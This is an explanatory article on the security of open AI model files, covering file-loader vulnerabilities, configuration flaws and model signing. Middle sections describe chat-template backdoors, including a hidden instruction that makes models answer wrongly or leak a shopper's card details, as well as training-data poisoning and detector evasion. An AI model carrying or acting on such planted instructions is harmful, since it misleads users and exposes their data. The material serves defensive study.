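GGUF labels each of a model's settings, so a developer can add one without affecting the others. Its predecessors stored the settings as an unlabelled list of values and did not name the model's architecture. As a result, a program could not tell what kind of model it had opened, and each new setting made files incompatible with older programs.

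The llama.cpp developers also needed good support for quantization, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for many laptops. Other formats had little or no support for 4-bit weights at the time.

GGUF is less strictly a data-only format than safetensors, because its metadata can include a chat template written in Jinja, a small template language. An inference program has to interpret the template to use it, but not to load the weights, so the template is a separate risk.

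The two formats also describe a tensor's size differently. Safetensors gives a start, an end and a shape, and the loader can check that they agree. GGUF gives only a start and the dimensions, so the loader has to calculate the size. The loader can then compare the result with the length of the file, but only if the programmer included that check and did the arithmetic safely.

### Mistakes in the programs that read GGUF

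Computers store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits, and a result that is too large loses its highest bits, which is called integer overflow. The largest number that fits in 8 bits is 255, so 16 × 17 comes out as 16 instead of 272. If a program uses that answer to reserve memory and then copies in all 272 bytes, the last 256 overwrite whatever was stored next to the reserved block. Real loaders can handle much larger numbers, but an attacker can put values in a file that are large enough to overflow.

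llama.cpp had this flaw in the function that opens GGUF files. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) records that an overflow there could make the program read and write outside the memory it had reserved. OSV published the entry in July 2025 with a severity of 8.9 out of 10, and the developers fixed the flaw.

The fix missed some of the calculations in the same function. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* reports that a crafted file could still make the program reserve too little memory and then write at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end. This second flaw became public in March 2026, and build b8146 of llama.cpp fixes it. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) lists the llama.cpp packages in two Ubuntu releases as still needing evaluation. A third release reached the end of its support before its package was evaluated.

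Red Hat's *CVE-2026-33298* describes another overflow, in the function that calculates a tensor's size in bytes, that could let an attacker run code. A data-only file can therefore have the same result as a malicious pickle file, but the attack is harder. The attacker needs a flaw in the particular program and version that the victim uses, and usually has to get past the operating system's protections. An attacker who uses pickle needs only a file that names the right function.

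#### The Ollama leak

Ollama is a popular program for running models on a personal computer or server, and it can also quantize models that users upload. In *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the security company Cyera described a flaw in the quantization step, CVE-2026-7482, with a severity of 9.1. Ollama used the tensor sizes declared in the uploaded file without checking them against the amount of data supplied. If a declared size was far too large, Ollama read into neighbouring memory and saved the contents in the new model.

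That memory could contain other users' conversations, the instructions given to models, and keys for other online services. An attacker could then use Ollama's ordinary function for publishing models to copy the result elsewhere. No step required a password. The flaw did not itself let the attacker run code, but a data leak may be just as bad for a company whose staff paste contracts and source code into a shared server.

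Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. It reports that Ollama accepts connections from any network by default, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* states that the default is to accept them only from the same machine. If Red Hat is right, the owners of these servers, or whoever packaged the software for them, must have changed the setting.

The figure also counts all reachable servers, whether or not they had the flaw. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that Ollama released the fix in version 0.17.1 on February 25. Some owners had probably installed it before Cyera's announcement ten weeks later. The fixed version compares the declared number of elements with the actual size of the data before quantizing.

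Cyera may not have been the only one to find the mistake. The CERT Coordination Center's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) describes a nearly identical flaw, listed separately as CVE-2026-5757, which the researcher Jeremy Brown found with the help of AI. The center, which helps researchers and software makers coordinate fixes, first notified Ollama in February. In April it reported that it had been unable to reach the company and that no patch was available. If the two entries describe the same mistake, users already had a fix by then but didn't know how urgent it was.

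### Faults of the format and faults of the reader

Loading a file that contains no code can still do harm, as the llama.cpp and Ollama flaws show. But those flaws were in particular programs, whereas pickle's danger is part of the format, because every complete pickle reader has to call the functions a file names.

Security fixes can disrupt users less with a data-only format than with pickle. Ollama could reject GGUF files that declare a tensor larger than their data without affecting anyone's models, because no legitimate file does this. When PyTorch restricted pickle, some legitimate models no longer loaded by default.

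Some faults involve both the format's rules and the programs that read the files. When the safetensors rules left open how to treat a repeated name, programs could interpret the same file differently without breaking any rule. The remedy was to clarify the rules and correct each program that did not follow them.

A format's design can also make bugs in its loaders more or less likely. GGUF has 13 types of metadata value, including arrays that can be nested, and every string and array has a length that the loader must check. A safetensors loader has much less to interpret. It's hard to say how much the format's design matters, because the main loaders are also written in different languages, C++ for GGUF and Rust for safetensors.

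Rust, a memory-safe language, checks that any item a program looks up in a block of memory lies inside the block, and stops the program if it does not. C++ normally leaves that check to the programmer. The 2023 audit by Dahlgren and colleagues found an integer overflow in the safetensors library too, which is written in Rust. The library multiplied a tensor's dimensions without checking the result, so a crafted file could pass as valid. When a program then tried to read beyond the data, Rust stopped it. The attacker could crash the program, but a similar mistake in llama.cpp's C++ code allowed writing into other memory. The safetensors library now checks each multiplication and rejects the file at the start if one overflows.

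Ollama's developers also used a memory-safe language, Go, but it did not prevent the leak. Go includes a package called `unsafe` that lets programmers bypass its memory protections, often for speed, and The Hacker News reported that Ollama used it in the function that read too far. When auditors checked safetensors in 2023 for code that bypasses memory protections, they found none in the main library and only a little in the part that connects it to Python, where it mapped files into memory.

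Each program that reads a format needs its own checks. *Security Advisory* (2026), posted to the public mailing list oss-security in May 2026, reports six further flaws in GGUF readers. The findings were posted the day they were made and are unconfirmed. According to the post, the C++ reader rejects tensors with more than four dimensions, but the Python reader has no such limit, and a crafted file could make it try to read about 32 gigabytes. Python is memory-safe, so this would probably stall or crash the program, but people use the Python reader to inspect and convert files, sometimes before deciding whether to trust them.

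## What a safe weight file does not cover

Safetensors prevents a weight file from running code when a program loads it, but a model repository also holds other files. Transformers and similar libraries read several of them before the model produces any output. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that some of these files could run code and that others could secretly change the instructions a model receives. The weights themselves can also contain a backdoor, which a safetensors file stores as ordinary numbers.

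### What the other files do

Suppose a model's configuration file, `config.json`, gives the model type as "llama" and the number of layers as 32. Transformers looks up "llama" in its own table of designs, finds the matching Python class and builds a model with 32 layers. Whoever wrote the file can choose any design in the table but cannot add one.

The tokenizer also turns the model's numerical output back into text, and tampering with it can do harm even if it contains no code. If someone edited its table so that the number for "deny" came out as "allow", a program that used the model to approve payments would receive the wrong answer even though the weights were sound. A few test questions would probably expose a change to such a common word, but might not expose a change to a rare one.

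Transformers is supposed to run a repository's own Python code only if the user switches on `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default. With the option off, loading a stranger's model should run only code already on the user's machine. According to Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, an account of a flaw the company found in Transformers, many organisations have built their security policies around this setting.

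The setting doesn't affect scripts that users run themselves. Pluto Security cites a malicious Hugging Face repository that the security firm HiddenLayer reported in 2026. It reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, and contained a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Victims had to run one of its scripts themselves, so the download count doesn't show how many people it harmed.

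### When a model's files choose the code

Pluto Security found a flaw, CVE-2026-4372, that allowed a model to run an attacker's code even with `trust_remote_code` off. Transformers copied every field in `config.json`, including internal fields that only the library's own code was meant to set, into the model's settings object. One of these internal fields selected the program that computes attention, the calculation that relates each piece of text to the others.

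Since March 2025, Transformers had also been able to download such programs, called kernels, from Hugging Face. If the field held a name of the form "owner/repository", the library downloaded the Python package at that address and imported it, which ran code inside the package. An attacker needed only one extra line in `config.json` and a second repository to hold the code.

As precautions, Hugging Face's Transformers library removed the internal field when it saved a configuration and overwrote a similar public field when it loaded one. However, it left the internal field in place on loading, when it needed to be removed.

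Pluto Security traced the flaw to version 4.56.0, released on August 29, 2025. Version 5.3.0 fixed it 187 days later, on March 4, 2026. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a copy of the official entry, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto's narrower range is probably right, because Pluto identified the change that introduced the vulnerable code.

The attack worked only if the user had installed an optional package called `kernels`. The vulnerable versions of Transformers had about 232 million downloads during those six months, but `kernels` had only about 1.7 million. Pluto argues that this concentrated the risk, because companies with powerful graphics processors are the most likely to install the package. That may be true, but 232 million still greatly overstates how many installations an attacker could have reached, because the attack needed `kernels` and because download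 counts include repeated downloads by automated systems.

With Hugging Face's fix, Transformers ignores the dangerous internal field, and a similar one, when it reads `config.json`. It also refuses to load a kernel from outside Hugging Face's official collection unless `trust_remote_code` is on. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields, because a list of forbidden ones works only if the developers anticipate every dangerous field.

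#### A file that overrode the user

A second flaw in Transformers became public in June 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes how it affected LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. A LightGlue model contains another model, so Transformers has to load a second configuration while it loads the first. When loading the second, it took the value of `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded `config.json` instead of from the user, so the model's publisher could turn the option on even if the user had turned it off.

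Version 5.5.0 fixed this, so anyone who had upgraded to 5.3.0 because of the earlier flaw had to upgrade again. GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, records that a working demonstration exists and lists several of Red Hat's AI products as affected because they include Transformers.

A script for converting older models had a related flaw. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the script used text from the model's file to run Python code without properly checking the text first. The finders reported the flaw in October 2025, the vendor rejected the report in November, and the finders published the flaw in December without a patch.

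#### Settings that could call any function

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a similar problem in January 2026 in three other libraries:

- NeMo, Nvidia's framework for building AI models;
- Uni2TS, which Salesforce uses for models that forecast trends;
- FlexTok, an image-processing library from Apple and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne.

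All three libraries used Hydra, an open-source tool for managing settings, to build parts of a model from a description in its metadata. Hydra's `instantiate` function takes a class name and arguments and creates an object of that class. The libraries' developers seem to have overlooked that it also accepts the name of any Python function and calls it. A text file of settings could therefore call any function by name, as the GLOBAL and REDUCE instructions do in a pickle file.

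Uni2TS and FlexTok load weights only from safetensors files. Uni2TS read its settings from `config.json`, while FlexTok could also read them from the metadata inside the safetensors file. The safetensors library correctly returned that metadata as text, but FlexTok passed the text to Hydra, which called whatever function the text named.

The developers of all three libraries fixed the flaws in 2025 with lists of permitted classes or modules. Nvidia had to do more than check names, because Python packages often contain references to other packages, so a name that begins with `nemo` can lead to a function that runs operating system commands. NeMo 2.3.2 therefore checks the name, imports the object and then checks what it is and where it came from. Hydra's developers wrote a list of forbidden functions, but Unit 42 found it easy to get around, and Hydra's documentation warns users not to rely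 on the list alone.

As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious models that used these flaws. But the team counted more than a hundred Python libraries that Hugging Face models use, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way. A library can use Hydra safely, for example by building its settings from a source it controls, so each of these libraries needs its own check.

In each of these cases, the developers let data from the model determine which code would run. The data named a repository in CVE-2026-4372, switched on an option in CVE-2026-5241 and named a function in the libraries that used Hydra. The ordinary use of `config.json` is safer because a model's publisher can only pick from a list that the library's developers wrote. Anything outside that list should need permission directly from the user, never from a downloaded file.

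### Loading a model in a sandbox

PyTorch's `weights_only` and Transformers' `trust_remote_code` have both failed to stop attacks they were meant to prevent. Pluto Security therefore recommends treating model loading as code execution, whatever the settings. It advises loading models in an isolated container with no passwords or access keys, no outgoing network connection and access to as few files as possible.

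A company could download a model on one machine and load it on another that has no internet connection. An attack using CVE-2026-4372 would then have failed, because the second machine could not have fetched the attacker's package. Code already among the downloaded files could still run, but there would be no passwords for it to steal and it could not send data out.

A model that loads safely in a sandbox may still be unsafe to load elsewhere, because malicious code can check for a network connection and do nothing if it finds none. The company should therefore run the model only in the sandbox. This is difficult when the model works as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools such as a web browser, because the tools need access outside the sandbox. Even without tools, the model's answers have to leave the sandbox, and they may be deliberately wrong.

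### Chat templates that add hidden instructions

An attacker can make a model give wrong answers by editing its chat template, without changing its weights or running any code outside the template. The chat template arranges the conversation for the model. It can contain conditions and loops, and the inference program runs it on every request. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the templates of ordinary GGUF models. These lines check the user's latest message for a certain phrase. If the phrase is there, the template puts an extra instruction at the start of the text the model receives, ahead of any instructions from the company that operates the model. Otherwise, the text is the same as the original template would produce.

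In their main experiment, the phrase was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but incorrect answers. The researchers tested 18 models on 500 factual questions, using the original and altered templates, each with and without the phrase. Average accuracy was 89.6 percent with the original template and no phrase. The phrase or the altered template alone made almost no difference, but together they reduced accuracy to 14.8 percent.

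The wrong answers were hard to spot. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for him, one model correctly answered the priesthood. With the altered template and the phrase, it answered medical doctor.

The attack can do more damage when the model is an agent. In another test, an agent used a web browser to buy two items from a mock shop, and words on the payment form triggered the altered template. In all four trials, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual. Four trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but on two larger sets of agent tasks the attack succeeded between 19 and 83 percent of the time, depending on the model and the tasks.

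Common defences look for hostile instructions in emails, web pages and other material that reaches an agent while it works. They missed this attack because the instruction came from the template. One defence did cut the attack's success rate against one model from 83 to 36 percent, but it also stopped that model from completing any legitimate tasks.

Restricting what a template can do on the machine does not help either, because the altered templates use only conditions and text, which legitimate templates also need. Such restrictions fixed a 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python, a program for running GGUF models, that had allowed a template to run Python code. When the researchers uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, its scanners raised no warnings because they check for malware and unsafe pickle files. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, which makes a program for running models, had committed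 to a fix when the researchers published their results.

Many people get their GGUF files from volunteers, who make smaller quantized versions of the full-size weights that the original developers usually publish. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same kind of attack on templates that come with the tokenizer, so users of safetensors models face it too.

A user can compare the template in a download with the one the original developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this, but warn that it would also flag templates that many companies have changed for good reasons. Central review by a hub might work better. In April 2026, Hugging Face held about 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct chat templates, so reviewers could examine each template once and then look only at new ones. An attacker could encode the added lines to get past a simple automated search, but a human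 reviewer might still question why a template contained encoded text.

### Backdoors in the weights

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a phrase in the prompt. An attacker can create one by fine-tuning a good model (training it further) on a small set of poisoned examples, and then upload it. An attacker can also put poisoned documents on public websites, where a developer might collect them as training data and unknowingly publish a backdoored model.

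Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how many such documents an attacker would need. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random word fragments. This was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

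The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model. The largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training data for a model with 13 billion weights.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. For the largest models in this study, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. Writing that many would take a much larger operation than writing 250 web pages, which one person could plausibly do.

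The study does not show that 250 documents could plant a dangerous backdoor in a finished product. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and their effects as low-stakes. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model tested was also small by current standards. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many weights.

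The researchers also fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. This experiment is closer to downloading a modified model from a stranger, who controls all of the fine-tuning examples and can upload the result immediately afterwards.

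### Looking for a backdoor in a downloaded model

The obvious way to find a backdoor is to try many possible triggers and see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this on some of the roughly 800 backdoored models they had made from six open models. They assumed that a defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model. They added each of about 24,000 candidate words and word fragments to about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they caused that behaviour.

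The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Some of the other backdoors barely worked, so there was little to find. In other cases, random words had the same effect as the trigger. One model was supposed to label harmful requests as unsafe, but 97 percent of the random candidates made it label them safe. A defender would have good reason to reject such a model, but could not tell from this test whether anyone had planted a backdoor.

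These results are also better than a real defender could expect, because the true trigger was always among the candidates. Testing 24,000 single-word candidates on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs of the model. With two-word triggers, there would be 576 million candidates, far too many to test.

*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that shortens the search for the phrase that triggers a backdoor. The paper reports that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner therefore prompts the model with markers from its chat template, collects the text the model produces and looks for fragments that might be triggers. It then measures whether a fragment draws an unusual share of the model's attention and makes its output much more predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so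 the scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reported few false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it has more difficulty with models that write many different pieces of insecure code, and it found a working trigger in most but not all of six such models.

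Memorised text may also help little when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that misbehaved when a user seemed obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The researchers tested only the idea of finding triggers in a model's unprompted text, not Microsoft's complete scanner. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that earlier researchers have also built triggers from short pieces of text scattered through a conversation, and backdoors that activate when someone fine-tunes the model.

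A defender can also examine the weights without running the model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduced each adapter (a small file of extra weights) to 20 statistics and trained a detector on clean and poisoned adapters. It correctly classified every new adapter in their tests, which covered three model families. A detector trained this way may do worse on kinds of attack that were not in its training data.

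Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models without using such examples. Khilar then tested the method against an attacker who knew about it and trained the model to evade it. The method failed on all of those models, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

A company could also monitor a model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites earlier work in which simple detectors used a model's internal activity to predict that it was about to misbehave. They were almost perfectly accurate on models that researchers had backdoored for the purpose. A company could use such a detector without knowing the backdoor's trigger, but the detector might fail on a different model or on one that an attacker had trained to evade it.

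Finding a trigger is good evidence against a model, but a search that finds nothing does little to show that the model is safe. No method that Hughes and colleagues tried found every backdoor, and they expect the most dangerous triggers to depend on the model's situation rather than particular words. A user who can't rule out a backdoor can still limit what it could do, for example by having a person approve payments and by reviewing the code the model writes.

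### Which defence works against which threat

In the table, safe configuration handling means that only the user or the installed software can decide which code runs. The sandbox has no passwords and no network connection. Behavioural testing includes searches for hidden triggers.

| Threat | Data-only weights | Safe configuration handling | Sandboxing | Behavioural testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
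| Hostile instructions in a pickle file | Prevent it | No effect | Limits the damage | Unlikely to find it |
| Settings or metadata that choose which code runs | No effect | Prevents it | Limits the damage | Unlikely to find it |
| Hostile Python code that the user agreed to run | No effect | No effect | Limits the damage | Unlikely to find it |
| A bug in the program that reads the weights | Little effect | No effect | Limits the damage | Unlikely to find it |
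| An altered tokenizer or chat template | No effect | No effect, unless the user also compares the files with the developer's originals | Does not correct the answers | May find it |
| A backdoor in the weights | No effect | No effect | Does not correct the answers | May find it |

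## What a signature on a model proves

A valid signature on a model shows that its files have not changed since someone signed them with a particular private key or under a particular login. It is not evidence that the files were safe or good when they were signed. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry project Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing but warns that it does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Staff of Google, Nvidia and other companies wrote the paper.

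A signature means users don't have to trust everyone who handled a file. Suppose Lakeside, the invented company from the earlier example, signs its model Heron. A user who knows Lakeside's public key can download Heron from a hub or a stranger's server and still check whether it is the model Lakeside signed.

### Signing a folder of files

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a format for this, OpenSSF Model Signing or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it covers weights, configuration and tokenizer with a single signature:

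1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It stores the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them in one small file, called a bundle, beside the model.
5. The user's program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the list.

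The steps are the same for three toy files that each contain one short word. These are the first characters of their real SHA-256 hashes:

| File | Contents | Hash in the manifest |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | test | 9f86d081… |
| `tokenizer.json` | abc | ba7816bf… |
| `model.safetensors` | hello | 2cf24dba… |

Computers usually store "h" as 01101000 and "H" as 01001000, so changing one bit turns "hello" into "Hello". The hash of the weight file then begins 185f8db3. The manifest still lists the old hash, which begins 2cf24dba, so verification fails. An attacker could put the new hash in the manifest, but Lakeside's signature would then no longer match the manifest, and the attacker doesn't have the key to make a new one.

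Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) shows the same thing on a real model, IBM's Granite 3.2. After signing the folder, the engineers deleted `config.json`, and the check failed with the message "Signature mismatch".

If a publisher signs each file separately, an attacker can combine this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, and every signature will still be valid. Signing only the weights is worse, because it leaves the chat template and configuration open to change. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* reports that signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack it describes, but that publishers on open hubs rarely do so.

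With a manifest, a user can also check only the files they need, such as the safetensors version in a repository that also offers pickle. The program that loads the model must then load only files listed in the manifest. If it also reads a Python file that someone has added to the folder, the signature does not protect against that file.

Signing a model takes little time compared with reading and hashing its files. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the process on a server with 128 virtual processors. Hashing the 2.3 terabytes of Llama 3.1 405B took about 32 minutes, and signing added 0.6 seconds. A 30-gigabyte model, which fitted into the server's memory, took 1.5 seconds in all.

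### Keys and Sigstore

OMS lets the publisher choose how to sign. The simplest way is to sign with a bare private key and give users the matching public key. The publisher can also use a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party. Publishers can sign their own certificates or get them from a certificate authority, an organisation that checks the identity of whoever requests one.

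With any of these methods, the publisher usually has to guard a private key for months or years. A thief who copies it can sign malicious models until users learn to reject the key. Sigstore, the default in the OMS software, avoids this with a key that the publisher uses once and throws away:

1. The publisher's program creates a new pair of keys.
2. The publisher logs in with an account at, say, Google or Microsoft. The login service returns a token, a short signed statement that this person controls the address releases@lakeside.example.
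3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the address, typically for 10 minutes.
4. The program signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log.
5. Rekor adds an entry and returns proof that the entry is in the log. The program puts this proof in the bundle and discards the private key.

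The certificate expires long before most users download the model. They can still verify the signature, because the log entry's timestamp shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid.

Rekor is a transparency log, a public list designed so that its operator can add entries but nobody can remove them unnoticed. It combines the hashes of neighbouring entries in pairs, then repeats this with the results until only one hash, the top hash, remains. In a log with eight entries, someone who holds entry 3 needs only three other hashes to recompute the top hash: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. For a log with a billion entries, 30 hashes are enough. If the operator altered an old entry, anyone who had kept an earlier top hash could show that the new log was not a continuation of the old one.

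Because the log is public, Lakeside can watch it for signatures under its own name. An entry that nobody at the company remembers making would suggest a stolen login or a dishonest employee. A rogue insider could still release a model in the company's name, but could not keep the signature secret. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents this monitoring as a way to stop such releases, but users who downloaded the model before Lakeside noticed would have accepted it, and if Lakeside never checks the log, nobody may notice at all.

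Meiklejohn and colleagues accept this limit. They argue that the security field has never fully prevented malware or stolen passwords, so model hubs should aim to detect misuse. Their precedent is Certificate Transparency, a system that records website certificates in public logs and was created after a 2011 break-in at the certificate authority DigiNotar.

### Whose signature to expect

Fulcio gives a certificate to anyone who can log in, including attackers. An attacker could change Heron's weights, write a new manifest and sign it as mallory@mail.example. The signature, certificate and log entry would all be genuine. The program would reject the altered model only if the user had specified releases@lakeside.example as the expected signer.

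The OMS command for checking a Sigstore signature therefore requires the signer's identity and the login service that verified it, as well as the model and its bundle. CoSAI recommends that a company keep a list of the identities it accepts and compare the signer with that list before checking anything else. IBM, which signs Granite models as an experimental feature, tells users to expect granite.preview@ibm.com as the signer's identity.

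A user still has to learn which identity to expect. If an attacker's page offers a copy of Heron along with instructions to expect releases@lakes1de.example, a user who follows them will see "Verification succeeded". Signing protects against such lookalike names only if the user already knows the real name or gets it from a source the attacker doesn't control.

Simon Josefsson (2026) made a related complaint on the oss-security mailing list. PGP, an older signing system, has always had trouble getting the right public keys to users. Josefsson suggested that this may be because PGP's developers at least try, while the developers of newer tools have given up. That seems a little harsh on Sigstore, since people can recognise an address at ibm.com much more easily than a long string of digits. But Sigstore doesn't identify which address belongs to the maker of a given model.

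### Who signs models

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its model signing software on April 4, 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). Engineers from Google, Nvidia and the security firm HiddenLayer led the work. The specification followed in June.

Nvidia was the first large user. According to Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, since March 2025. Its example of a signed model is Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. A user who checks that model with Nvidia's certificate learns that Nvidia published this copy, but must trust Nvidia that it is the model Meta made.

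Nvidia signs just before publication, so the signature can't reveal changes made between training and signing. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible, ideally at the end of training, and again at publication. Nvidia's instructions also tell users to download the certificate from the NGC service itself. An intruder who controlled that service might be able to replace the model, signature and certificate together, so a cautious user would keep a copy of the certificate from an earlier visit.

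OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's model hub, signs each model during the upload, under the uploader's Kaggle identity, and shows the result on the model's page. Publishers don't have to do anything extra, which would remove most of the effort that puts them off signing. The prototype also ties the signature to the Kaggle account, so someone who stole the account could probably use it to get valid signatures.

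Hugging Face supports an older method, signed git commits. Its repositories use git, which records each change as a commit and lets people enter any name as the author. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* gives the example of a user committing as Elon Musk. To guard against this, publishers can sign their commits with GPG, a common PGP program, and upload the public key to their account. The hub then marks the commits as "Verified". Publishers can also store an OMS bundle in a repository like any other file, but the "Verified" mark refers only to the commit's signature.

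Very few publishers have used the feature. The most recent large count is in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which compared Hugging Face with three sites for ordinary software. On Hugging Face, the researchers counted commits to models with at least five of them. The figures are for 2023:

| Site | Share signed | Share of signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | 97.1% | 72.9% |
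| Docker Hub (packaged applications) | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (models) | 0.06% | 23.9% |

Of 2.02 million commits on Hugging Face, about 1,240 had a signature, and the site verified 296 of those signatures, or roughly one for every 6,800 commits. The researchers could not tell why the others failed, because Hugging Face does not publish its users' keys. Many may have come from honest people who never uploaded a key.

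The count is three years old and predates OMS. By comparison, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59 percent of 5.87 billion public git commits, almost 300 times the rate on Hugging Face.

Maven Central's figure is probably so high because the site requires signatures. But more than a quarter of its signatures failed the researchers' checks, nearly always because the public key was missing, expired or faulty. A hub that required signing could get most publishers to sign, but it would also have to manage their keys or use something like Sigstore, which avoids long-lived keys that publishers could lose.

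### The case for signing

Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that users must take a publisher's description of a model at face value. They cite attackers who imitated well-known organisations on Hugging Face, and researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for the site. A signature check would expose a model uploaded with a stolen token if the real owner signs with a separate identity, but perhaps not if the hub signs automatically for whoever holds the token.

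They expect people to object that models and their tools are changing too fast for a standard, and that any solution would add too much overhead. To address the first objection, they propose that hubs sign and verify models, so that no one has to build signing into every machine-learning framework. OMS also works with any file format, so a new format would not make it obsolete. Their timings are good evidence against the second objection.

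CoSAI focuses more on what happens after something goes wrong. In its scheme, a signature attaches a claim to an identity, and users decide which identities to trust. If users learn that a publisher signed a false claim, they can stop accepting its models. A company that discovers a bad model could also search its signed records for every product that contains it.

Signing eliminates the risk of a dishonest hub altering a model only if users check the signature against the right identity, so CoSAI goes too far in writing that signing eliminates this risk completely. Even if a company signs everything, a stranger could still pass off a model as that company's to anyone who doesn't know to expect a signature, although CoSAI argues that nobody could. Google (2025) adds the condition that nobody has compromised the systems on which the developer trained the model.

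### When nobody checks the signature

A signature protects users only if someone verifies it, and there is little evidence that many people do. Nguyen and colleagues found no checks of a model's origin among the recurring patterns in code that used flagged models. Kliukovkin (2026) reports in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that companies running models on large groups of servers often have software that verifies signatures on programs before they start, but that the models are downloaded separately later and any check on them is still manual.

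Kliukovkin contributes to KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on such servers, and has proposed that KServe verify each model while downloading it. The main worry was that this would cause delays. In tests with 140 gigabytes of data, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights, a plain download took 37 minutes. Hashing the data during the download added less than 0.1 percent to that time, while hashing it afterwards, in a second pass over the disk, added 53 percent. These figures exclude the time for checking the signature itself, which does not depend on the model's size.

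An attacker who controls the storage can delete a model's signature, so in the proposed strict mode KServe would refuse to start a model whose signature is missing. It would also refuse if the checking program crashed. The attacker could then stop the service from starting, but Kliukovkin considers this the right trade-off. A milder mode, in which KServe would start the model and issue a warning, is meant only for the changeover.

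The attacker could also supply an old version of the model that the publisher did sign, perhaps one with a fault that the publisher has since fixed. Kliukovkin writes that a signature verifies "provenance, not intent". The remedy is to specify the expected model's name and version as well as its signer, though the proposal leaves open how a server would know which version is the latest.

The KServe community was still reviewing the proposal when Kliukovkin published it. A company that turned on such a check today could run very few models from open hubs, because so few are signed. It could instead review a model once, sign the copy itself and set its servers to accept only its own signature. The servers would then run exactly the files its staff had reviewed, but the company would still have no proof of where those files originally came from.

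### Copies that break the chain

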